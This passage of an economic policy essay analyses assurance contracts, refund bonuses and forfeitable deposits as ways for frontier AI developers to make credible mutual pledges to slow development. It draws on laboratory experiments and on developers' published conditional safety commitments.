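The two kinds of bonus differed significantly in cost, but the difference in their success rates was not statistically significant. When every pledge earned a bonus, students waited and then rushed to pledge in the last few seconds, and some campaigns narrowly missed their targets. With the early deadline, many of these pledges came earlier.

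Two of these findings should worry a sponsor. Organisers paid bonuses in 33 to 40 percent of the campaigns that offered them, although in theory they would never have to, and the size of the bonus mattered more than the theory suggests. Only 49 percent of campaigns succeeded with an early bonus of 10 percent, compared with 50 percent with a flat bonus of 3 for anyone who pledged at least 30, and 63 percent with a flat bonus of 6.

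In these campaigns people gave money, and everyone benefited equally if the campaign succeeded. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment closer to a developers' pledge. Participants owned separate assets, as landowners do when a builder needs several adjoining plots. Each chose whether to sell, and the sales went through only if enough owners agreed. An owner who held out while the others sold could earn more than they did. Outsiders face the same temptation at a threshold of three or four. By the second half of the sessions, a bonus for those who had agreed to sell raised the number of sales by 35 percent and nearly doubled how often groups met the threshold.

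### A trial by post

Liu and colleagues also tested the design outside the laboratory, though not on a crowdfunding platform. In spring 2014 they wrote to 2,000 addresses in Rhode Island, asking for money to pay farmers to delay the hay harvest so that bobolinks, a grassland bird, could nest. Protecting one ten-acre field cost about $5,000. Some letters promised only a refund if the money fell short. Others added a bonus of $20 or $40, paid by a private supporter, for people who had pledged at least $40 or $60.

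About 1,500 letters reached households, and 66 households gave a total of $4,377. The bonus had no statistically significant effect on participation, although a real effect could easily go undetected in such a small sample. Some recipients found the offer strange because charities do not normally pay donors when a project fails. The team had calculated beforehand that it might owe as much as $4,960 in bonuses, almost the cost of the field.

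In 2021, Cason and colleagues called for field experiments with real campaigns, but nobody appears to have published one from a crowdfunding platform. The case for refund bonuses in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) still rests on laboratory work.

### Who would pay AI developers, and how much

Tabarrok's entrepreneur can afford to promise bonuses because she makes money when the contract succeeds. The sponsor of a restraint pledge would make nothing, since signers promise to restrain themselves and pay no one. The sponsor would need some other reason to want the slowdown.

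Liu and colleagues suggest that charities, researchers or government agencies could back such bonuses if they have enough money and are trusted to pay. For AI developers, probably only a very rich philanthropist or a state could do so. A state has more reason to, because most of the benefit of a safer pace would go to people outside the companies. But if the pledge failed, the state would have to explain to taxpayers why it had paid some of the world's most valuable companies when no slowdown had happened. Whoever the sponsor is, a payment tied to a promise to delay products may also break competition law.

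The developers could not easily fund the bonus themselves. If the four willing companies each paid 1 into a pool and each drew out 1 when the fifth refused, they would gain nothing.

To put rough figures on the bonus, suppose a developer with revenue of $40 billion a year would lose a fifth of it by pacing. The cost of 8 in the example is then $8 billion, and one unit is $1 billion. The table shows what four bonuses would cost the sponsor under three assumptions.

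| How the sponsor sets the bonus | Bonus per signer | Bill if one developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Covers lawyers and management time only (assumed) | $20 million | $80 million |
| Covers a signing cost of 0.5, including investors' reaction | $500 million | $2 billion |
| Copies the laboratory's 20 percent rate | $1.6 billion | $6.4 billion |

A large foundation could pay the smallest of these bills. But $20 million is negligible to such a company, and the laboratory results suggest that small bonuses have less effect than the theory predicts. Only a few philanthropists could pay the largest bill.

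The sponsor's expected payment depends on how likely developers are to refuse. Suppose, as before, that each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of being unwilling on any terms, and that unwilling developers refuse. A pledge that needs all five then fails 41 percent of the time. The sponsor's expected payment is about 1.5r, or $1.5 billion if the bonus is $1 billion, and the most it could pay is 4r.

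*Signaling Quality*, a crowdfunding paper in *Management Science*, finds that this risk can be useful. Organisers of strong projects are less likely to have to pay out, so offering a bonus is evidence to investors that a project is strong. A sponsor that had spoken privately to all five companies could likewise offer a bonus to show that it expected them to sign. But a very rich or careless sponsor could make the same offer without knowing whether they would.

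### A developer that prefers to race

Suppose one of the five has a pacing cost of 20 instead of 8, perhaps because it is about to overtake the leader. If all five paced, it would get 15 − 20 = −5, so it refuses to sign when the other four do. The pledge fails and the sponsor owes four bonuses.

The other four companies will sign even if they already know the pledge will fail. Signing pays whatever the others do, which makes the contract strong but also means that a signature doesn't show whether the signer expects the pledge to work. The companies may well know more about one another's plans than the sponsor does, and could collect from a pledge they all knew would fail.

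Tabarrok models a large group of residents whose valuations are private and spread evenly between zero and a maximum. When the organiser chooses the terms that bring in the most money, the contract succeeds only about half the time, and the bonus is about as large as the price. He finds much better odds when valuations cluster around the average. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that the design raises little money when the organiser can't tell who values the good above some minimum. A sponsor can at least talk to every frontier developer, but each has commercial reasons to conceal how much it would lose by pacing.

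If the sponsor knows which developer is unwilling, it can name only the other four in the contract, as the organiser of an ordinary assurance contract can. With a bonus, signing is again the best choice for each of the four whatever the others do, and the most the sponsor could have to pay falls from 4r to 3r.

Paying the unwilling developer directly might also be cheaper. A payment of just over 5 would cover its loss from joining, and all five would pace, whereas four bonuses of 1 would cost 4 and produce no pacing. But once the companies learned that the sponsor pays reluctant developers, the others would have an incentive to claim that their own costs were also 20.

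### Signing for the money

Developers can also sign a pledge hoping it will fail. A commenter on *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem*, another LessWrong post, worried that some people would pledge only for the bonus, feel cheated when the project went ahead, and perhaps try to sabotage it.

The developer with a cost of 20 gains by signing only if the pledge fails. It receives the bonus r if another developer refuses and loses 5 if everyone else signs, so signing is worthwhile if it puts the chance that the other four will all sign below r/(r + 5). That threshold is about 17 percent with a bonus of 1 and 50 percent with a bonus of 5, so a larger bonus attracts more insincere signatures.

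Now suppose that two of the five developers have a cost of 20 and each knows this about the other. Each wants to sign while the other refuses. If they cannot coordinate and each signs with the same probability, a bonus of 1 leads each to sign one time in six. Both sign about 3 percent of the time, which binds all five developers, including the two that did not want the pledge. With a bonus of 5, both sign a quarter of the time.

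These figures assume that a bound developer keeps its promise. An insincere backer of a crowdfunding campaign has to pay if it succeeds, but a developer that signs insincerely can keep racing. If the other four pace, it gets 12, and if the pledge fails, it gets r. With no penalty for breach, signing and then racing beats refusing in every case, even for the ordinary developers with a cost of 8, so the sponsor could collect five signatures without slowing anyone down.

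A penalty that deters ordinary developers from cheating may not deter those with higher costs. Once four rivals are pacing, a developer with a cost of 8 gains 5 by cheating, while one with a cost of 20 gains 17. The bonus attracts both, and the sponsor cannot tell them apart from their signatures.

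## Conditional promises that AI developers and researchers have made or been asked to make

Since 2023, frontier developers have repeatedly promised to hold back their models under certain conditions. As with a contract, it helps to ask whom each promise binds, what triggers it, what happens to a company that breaks it, and how the company can withdraw.

Most of the conditions concern either what a model can do or what rivals do. A developer can test its own model, but finding out what rivals are doing is much harder because they may want to hide it. However, only a condition about rivals addresses the fear of slowing down alone.

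### Promises that depend on what a model can do

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if its model reaches a certain capability, it will take certain precautions or stop. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will not release it until it has safeguards that reliably block such help.

Anthropic published an early policy of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training more powerful models whenever it could not meet the safety standards it had set for them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to set their own risk thresholds and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

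Unlike the promises in an assurance contract, the sixteen promises did not depend on one another. The leading company usually reaches a dangerous capability first, so it might have to stop while the others carried on. In the running example, it would be the lone pacer, with a payoff of −5.

Anthropic gave up its original promise for much the same reason. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the precautions Anthropic intends to take whatever others do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that the risk of catastrophe was significant and that the company had a significant lead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors advanced rapidly.

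The new promise applies when Anthropic has a significant lead and could pause without falling behind. It may not apply often, since Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and it can rewrite the policy again.

One past delay fits the new condition fairly well. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought the company had probably given up much of a lead of several months.

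The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities but allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

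Google DeepMind has a looser equivalent. In its Frontier Safety Framework, the company recommends some precautions for the whole industry and says its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Clauses like these protect a careful company from the disadvantage of being cautious alone, but one careless company can lead the others to loosen their rules. If one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may relax its rules, and a third company might then cite OpenAI to justify relaxing its own. The requirement that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival should slow this process. Still, OpenAI's clause can only lower its obligations, whereas in an assurance contract a rival's signature can increase a company's obligations. DeepMind's wording could work in both directions, but the company doesn't say how many developers would be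 enough, and "may" leaves the decision to DeepMind.

OpenAI's oldest conditional promise, in its 2018 Charter, was more ambitious. OpenAI said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. It suggested that the trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and it has never announced that one met the condition.

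California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. But each developer writes its own framework and may change it if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law, so the fines may not cover promises that appear only in its scaling policy. A $1 million fine is also far less than the billions of dollars that pacing might cost.

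### Promises that depend on rivals

In June 2026, Anthropic came closer to the terms of an assurance contract. In its essay *When AI builds itself*, about AI systems that help to build their successors, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that if developers had reliable ways to check on one another, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

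A writer for the legal site Lawfare saw this as a market leader publicly saying it was prepared to halt its most lucrative products if its competitors did the same. Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

That criticism is about the threshold. Favaro and Clark did not name the developers, but they wrote that several well-resourced ones in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. If the condition covered six rivals and each had an independent 90 percent chance of being willing, there would be a 53 percent chance that all six were willing. With no list and no closing date, Anthropic could also keep waiting for one more company indefinitely.

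Favaro and Clark acknowledged that much was missing. They wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and that a developer can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo. They also argued that one company could pause at once, but that this would achieve much less and mainly change which company was in front.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a three-step plan. In the first step, each frontier developer gives independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, without waiting for anyone else. Amodei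 said some forms of coordination in the second step would need government support because they were legally difficult.

Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. A public promise by one company can therefore draw a matching promise from its closest rival without any contract. But this one was relatively easy to match, because a company can let evaluators in without slowing development. Evaluators would help with a restraint pledge mainly because they could later check whether a company was keeping it.

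In October, Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A limit on the speed of AI development would need this kind of measurement.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, though President Trump described it as morally binding.

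All five companies that this account treats as the main frontier developers signed, so the accord would have met even a threshold of five. Their signatures are weak evidence that they would sign a real restraint pledge. The accord didn't require any company to slow down, so none had a reason to stay out while the others did.

### The announcements of 30 November

Some actual restraint followed two months later, with the pretraining delay that Amodei announced in his second essay. Anthropic moved the start from November to January because it wanted more time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions). According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay.

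Anthropic moved staff into security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

The delay did not depend on what rivals did, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it slowed the company. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a fake pause.

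Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, but the company had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, that it was delaying a pretraining run by more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic did move something. That risk gives the company a reason to report the delay truthfully, but not to delay again.

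Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Funds that follow the MSCI indexes had to buy the shares that same day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. They may still have expected it to cost the company little, which would matter for the example, where nervous investors are one of the drawbacks of pacing.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. During that time, Anthropic may still use the model for alignment, safety and security work. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

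He called the rule an experiment and said the 14 days might increase. He also proposed a legally required waiting period for all frontier developers, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. He seems to think Anthropic can accept a 14-day wait on its own but should wait longer only if every developer must.

Even the longer wait might not gain much time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both rules in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Research slowed only a little because companies could keep using their previous AI model, which was nearly as good. These figures are only as reliable as the forecasting model, which has to predict how AI research will speed up.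 In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might give an extra year or two.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects to the condition itself. He argues that a company that believes it might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. He also calculates that even if no progress happened during each 14-day delay, the delays would add up to only 84 days over six more generations of models.

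Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. But it had released three models during the autumn, one ten days after Amodei's first essay and two on 9 November.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, asked developers to accept limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

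The main metric would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. At the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its model. The proposal built on an essay Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

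A shared measure would fix a weakness of if-then commitments. Each company now chooses its own tests and thresholds, so two companies that both say they will stop at a dangerous capability may mean quite different things. OpenAI has begun publishing its perplexity results, although it considers them commercially sensitive. But Altman and Brockman gave no figure for any threshold and did not say who would judge the safeguards or what a company would lose by ignoring the rules. OpenAI also accepts that applying the standards would take some judgement.

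Altman and Brockman made one promise that did not depend on rivals. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and they asked every frontier developer to say the same. It would be hard to catch a company breaking this promise, because nobody has defined what giving up control would look like.

They also complained that they had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which they said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar point about Anthropic's earlier, temporary pauses. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing common to all frontier developers, instead of occasional decisions to slow down.

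### What campaigners have asked for

Some campaigners have asked chief executives simply to state publicly that they would stop if everyone else did. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major developers did too.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. He answered, "I think so." He was expressing his own view and did not commit Google. On 30 November he also endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

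The blogger Scott Alexander has asked Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties took part. Amodei's second essay gives only a partial answer. He called a pause "infeasible and undesirable," arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. An agreement that included those states would remove only the first objection. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the company itself would make that judgment.

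Campaigners also disagree about whether to make a pause conditional. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but opposes making unilateral stopping the main demand. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should normally just stop, but that the two positions differ less in practice than they appear to.

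Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its capability research, move its researchers to alignment and product work, and resume if its pause does not lead others to pause. Continuing the pause depends on rivals, but the company starts it before knowing whether they will join.

In the running example, suppose a developer pauses for one month and, if all four rivals join by the end of it, all five pace for another eleven. If the rivals don't join, the developer loses a twelfth of the 5 it would lose by pacing alone for a year, or about 0.4. If they do, it gains 6 over the year. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance that all four will join is above about 6.5 percent. In the stag hunt, where a developer pacing alone loses 8, the chance must be above about 10 percent.

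These calculations assume that a lost month is only a twelfth as bad as a lost year. A company with a lead of only a few months might never make up the lost month. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rivals also have good reason not to follow.

Irving disagrees with people who assume that a company will find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others pause than to pause alone. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, but a conditional promise commits it to acting on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies tend not to do.

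An assurance contract would remove part of that ambiguity, because anyone can count signatures, but a company could not learn from it whether the other signers had stopped.

### A pledge for researchers

In May 2026, another proposal applied assurance contracts to individual researchers. Each would promise to stop work on advancing AI capabilities for an unspecified minimum number of months if enough colleagues across the frontier companies made the same promise.

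The first step would be a survey to find out whether enough researchers would take part and on what terms. Researchers would then sign on a website that showed running totals for each company, using labels such as "Organisation A" to protect the signers. Once there were enough signatures, the signers could take leave, refuse any work except safety research, or walk out against company policy. The proposer suggested including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

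The proposal was inspired by biologists' voluntary moratorium on creating "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. The proposer thinks even a pledge that never took effect would be useful, because it would either show how many researchers were willing to make personal sacrifices for a slowdown or weaken the argument that the industry can regulate itself.

A researcher can sign a pledge without the consent of a board or chief executive, but may lose their job for walking out. Those in the US on an H-1B work visa would then have 60 days to find a new employer to sponsor them. Researchers in China could also face pressure from the government.

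The organiser would also have to check that each signer worked for one of the companies, without revealing who they were. The proposer knew of no risk-free way to do this. Fake signatures could trigger the walkout with too few real participants, and people could lose their jobs if the list leaked.

A walkout might not slow AI much either. One commenter pointed out that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The commenter estimated that the companies just behind the leaders were only two to five months behind, so a year's pause would need xAI's researchers to join. The commenter also wanted signers to promise to work on safety rather than take a holiday, since that would probably do more good.

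Researchers could withdraw if their circumstances changed, and would have to if they left the company. Signers who stayed at work when the walkout began would pay no penalty. The Free State Project had the same weakness. But the walkout would begin soon after people signed if signatures came in quickly, and colleagues would notice who had stayed.

### What would make these promises binding

The table sets out the main promises and proposals as if they were contracts.

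| Promise or proposal | Whom it binds | When it applies | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy, version 3.0 | Anthropic | Its leaders see a significant risk and a significant lead | The lead disappears, or Anthropic rewrites the policy |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | OpenAI | A model reaches a listed capability | OpenAI adds the safeguards, or relaxes the rules after a rival's release |
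| Anthropic's June statement | Nobody (an expectation) | Other frontier developers verifiably slow or pause | Not stated |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | From signing | Any signer can stop complying |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic | Already in effect | Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | It trains a model that advances the frontier | After 14 days for each model |
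| OpenAI's capability thresholds | Nobody yet | A model reaches an agreed level | The developer shows that its safeguards are sufficient |
| Researchers' pledge | Individual signers | Enough colleagues sign | After K months |

None of these promises creates an obligation between developers. Even the six companies that signed the same accord cannot sue one another over it. Each company's promises are to the public or to itself, and it can usually change them without asking anyone.

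The 14-day wait has the clearest terms, because it specifies an event, a banned use of the model and a fixed length. Amodei could quite easily turn the longer wait he wants into an assurance contract. Anthropic would promise to wait 60 days after training each model that advances the frontier, and the promise would take effect once OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had signed the same one. The companies would still have to agree on which models advance the frontier, which research counts as capability work, and an independent person to settle disputes. Embedded evaluators might provide some of the evidence.

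Amodei has asked Congress for a law instead. A contract with those terms would settle who had to join and what they had to do. But a signer that secretly used its new model on day 15 would gain 45 days on its rivals. If caught, it would lose some of its reputation and perhaps the other companies' cooperation, but no money.

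## Deposits: how large a forfeitable bond must be

A deposit can stop a developer from breaking its pledge after an assurance contract takes effect, which the contract alone cannot do, but only if the developer expects to lose more by cheating than it gains.

### The basic condition

Suppose breaking the pledge is worth g to a signer, its deposit is D, and a signer that cheats loses the deposit with probability p. Cheating then costs pD on average, so a signer that cares only about its average payoff keeps its word if pD is greater than g, or equivalently if D is greater than g/p.

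In the running example, pacing costs a developer 8 and benefits it by 3, so g is 5 however many others pace. If every cheat loses its deposit, a deposit just over 5 is enough. If only half do, the deposit must exceed 10.

A cheater loses its deposit only if someone notices the breach, an adjudicator finds it proved, and the escrow agent refuses to return the money. If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, the chance of forfeiture is about 51 percent, so assuming one half is not especially pessimistic. The deposit must be larger still if an honest signer might lose it by mistake, because that makes honesty less rewarding. The chance of forfeiture that matters is the signer's own estimate, which will be low if a company thinks it can hide a training run.

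Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, proved how large the deposit must be in a contract that requires one from everyone. Players first decide simultaneously whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If anyone refuses, the institution returns all the money and the players play the ordinary game without deposits. If everyone pays, each player then decides how much to contribute to the public good, and the institution refunds only those who contribute their agreed share. When each deposit exceeds the cost of contributing minus the contributor's own benefit, contributing is the best choice whatever the others do. Paying the deposit is then never worse than refusing, just as signing is never worse than refusing when a contract needs all five developers.

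The economists had climate treaties in mind, where no world government can collect a fine. A government or company that has already handed over a deposit has in effect paid any fine in advance, and the institution only has to resist demands to give the money back. Gerber and Wichardt add that a signer can reasonably be required to show that it complied before getting its money back, whereas an offence normally has to be proved before a court imposes a fine.

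In their model each player's deposit can be different, which would matter among AI developers. The developer with a pacing cost of 20 gains 17 by cheating, so at a probability of one half its deposit must exceed 34. A uniform deposit of 10 would not deter it, and a uniform deposit of 35 would tie up more than three times as much of the other companies' money as necessary. But setting individual deposits requires some idea of each company's costs, and companies would prefer to understate their costs if higher costs meant larger deposits.

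*A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* (2012), a proposal for a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, uses a simpler rule, that each country's deposit should be at least what it costs the country to cut its emissions. In the running example this gives 8 rather than 5, because the rule ignores the benefit a signer gets from its own restraint. The margin is useful because a deposit of 8 still deters cheating as long as the chance of losing it is above 62.5 percent.

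In the stag hunt, deposits serve a different purpose, because a developer wants to cheat only if it fears that another will. A developer that thinks each of its four rivals is 80 percent likely to keep its word expects to lose about 1.9 by pacing, so a deposit of 2 that it would certainly forfeit by breaking its pledge is enough to make it pace. Once developers know that their rivals have the same incentive, they have less reason to fear cheating.

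### The cost of tying up money

A developer cannot spend escrowed money on chips or staff. If the money could earn 10 percentage points a year more elsewhere than in escrow, a deposit of 10 costs the developer 1 for each year of the pledge. The table shows what remains for each signer if all of them comply for a year and each deposits the smallest amount that deters cheating.

| Chance that a cheater loses its deposit | Deposit must exceed | Yearly cost at 10 percent | Each gets, with 3 signers | With 4 signers | With 5 signers |
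|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 25% | 20 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 | −4 | −1 | 2 |

If the probability of detecting a violation is one half, the cost of tying up the deposit cancels the gain of 1 that each member of a three-firm pledge earns, so the smallest pledge worth joining grows from three signers to four. At one in ten, only a pledge that every firm signs is worth joining. Poor monitoring is therefore expensive even if nobody cheats. The 10 percent cost of tying up cash is an assumption, and a company with plenty of idle cash would lose less.

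Gerber and Wichardt also consider an institution that keeps a small share of every deposit to cover its running costs, whether or not the agreement goes ahead. This fee brings back a coordination problem, because a developer who pays a deposit into a pledge that then fails no longer gets all of it back. Only two equilibria remain, one in which everyone pays and one in which nobody does. A refund bonus larger than the fee would remove the second. So would collecting the deposits only after enough developers have signed, provided that the pledge binds no one until the last deposit arrives.

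A signer must be able to afford both the restraint and the deposit. In the running example, that takes 8 + 5 = 13 if every breach is punished, and 18 if only half are. For players who cannot raise that much, Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing the task into stages. Each month or year, the institution checks everyone's contributions, returns the deposits, and collects them again for the next stage.

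If the gain from cheating for a year is 5 and accrues evenly, a month of cheating is worth about 0.42. With certain punishment, a deposit of just over 0.42 could then be reused for each of the twelve months, provided breaches are discovered within the month. If discovery takes three months, the deposit must cover three months of gains, or about 1.25, and the institution must hold it for three months after the pledge ends. A head start in AI may also be worth more per month the longer it lasts, in which case short stages reduce the required deposit by less.

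### Where forfeited money goes

A cheater loses the same amount whether the escrow agent destroys the forfeited bond, shares it among the signers that complied, or gives it to someone else. Where the money goes matters mainly because it changes what everyone else wants to happen.

If the escrow agent destroys a forfeited deposit, no signer profits from accusing another. But this threat is hard to keep, because after a breach all the signers, including the cheater, could do better by agreeing to split the money instead. A contract that the signers can amend by unanimous consent therefore does not guarantee that the money will be destroyed, and a developer that anticipates a settlement will expect to lose less than its full deposit.

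Sharing the money compensates the companies that kept their word. If one of five signers races, each of the other four gets 4 instead of 7, a loss of 3. A forfeited deposit of 10 gives each of them 2.5, which makes up most of that loss and may persuade them to go on pacing. But if the deposit is above 12, each of them does better when a rival cheats and forfeits it than when everybody complies. This limit is 9 with four signers and 6 with three.

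This is a difficulty because the deposit often has to be larger than that. In a three-firm pledge with a deposit of 10, if one signer breached, the other two would each get −2 from pacing and 5 from the deposit. Their total of 3 would be more than the 1 they would each get if all three complied. Each signer would therefore have a reason to accuse the others on thin evidence or to make it hard for them to comply. The contract could avoid this by capping each honest signer's share at its loss of 3 (from 1 to −2) and sending the rest elsewhere. Competition authorities may still scrutinize an arrangement in which rivals pay one another, since cartels have also used deposits to enforce their agreements.

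Paying a forfeited deposit to a third party, such as a charity or a national treasury, keeps the money away from competitors. Because the recipient gains when a breach is found, it should have no say in whether one occurred. Deterrence is weaker if the cheater likes the recipient. Suppose a developer values each dollar that goes to AI safety research at 20 cents. Losing a deposit of 10 to a safety charity costs it only 8, so the deposit must be 12.5 to impose a real loss of 10. A treasury probably avoids this problem, since companies are unlikely to value payments to it.

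### Experiments with deposits

Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested the mechanism in the laboratory. Participants decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit, then chose how much to contribute to a public good. If enough of them joined, the agreement took effect and members who complied got their deposits back. If too few joined, everyone who had paid a deposit got an immediate refund and the group played the ordinary game.

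When the agreement needed every participant, the groups achieved nearly all the available gains. When it needed only some of them, deposits were far less effective and in some cases made matters worse. The running example suggests that this is because a deposit removes the temptation to cheat after signing but not the larger temptation to stay out. When three developers pace, an outsider gets 9 and a signer gets at most 1.

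In an earlier experiment described by McEvoy (2008), coalition members could violate their commitments and had to pay for enforcement themselves. Total contributions fell, partly because covering that cost meant a coalition needed more members to be worth joining, and partly because many members broke their commitments anyway. Contributions rose significantly when the rules required everyone to join. The table above also shows cost raising the minimum number of members, as the deposit increases the smallest useful pledge from three signers to four.

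The theory also appears to be too pessimistic about small deposits. In Cherry and McEvoy (2017), *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, deposits too small to deter a selfish player still raised group contributions, even when the benefits of the public good were uncertain. Cherry and McEvoy think paying the deposit works as a coordination device, as it would in the stag hunt, where a deposit of 2 can be enough. This result is encouraging for developers who mostly want reassurance. But a laboratory participant risks a few dollars and plays for an hour or so, and small sums may have less influence on a company that employs people to estimate the gain from racing.

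Players can also pay each other for cooperating. In *Preplay Contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Andreoni and Varian, 1999), each of two players could promise the other a payment for cooperating, and the experimenters enforced the promises. Cooperation rose from about a quarter of choices to about half, well short of the complete cooperation that theory predicts.

In the running example, each developer could promise 1.3 to every rival that paces. If all five pace, each pays out 5.2 and receives 5.2, so the payments cancel out. A lone racer would pay 5.2 and receive nothing, which reduces its payoff from 12 to 6.8, slightly less than the 7 it would get by pacing. If the developers all trusted one another to pay, none would have to leave money idle. Since they do not, somebody would have to hold at least 5.2 from each, and the arrangement becomes a deposit shared among compliers again.

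*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies commitments in a mathematical model of an AI race. Two developers compete for a prize over about 100 rounds. A developer that takes safety precautions pays a cost in each round. One that skips them avoids this cost and moves 1.5 times as fast, but it may lose everything in a disaster. If the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent, both developers would be better off if both took precautions, yet skipping them spreads because developers in the model tend to copy whoever is doing best.

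Han and colleagues then allowed the two developers to promise each other to be safe. The promise counted only if both made it, as in an assurance contract with a threshold of two. A developer that promised and then cheated lost speed rather than money, and the full penalty cut its speed from 1.5 to 0.5. In one version the other developer imposed the penalty and lost some speed itself, and in another an outside institution imposed it. Developers that never promised could take risks without punishment.

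Both versions made unsafe play less common in the range where it did harm. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers survived by promising safety and then breaking the promise. A deposit has an advantage here because honest signers sacrifice nothing to punish the cheater. The model has only two developers and assumes how effective the penalty is, so it is better evidence for the logic of voluntary commitments than for any particular size of penalty.

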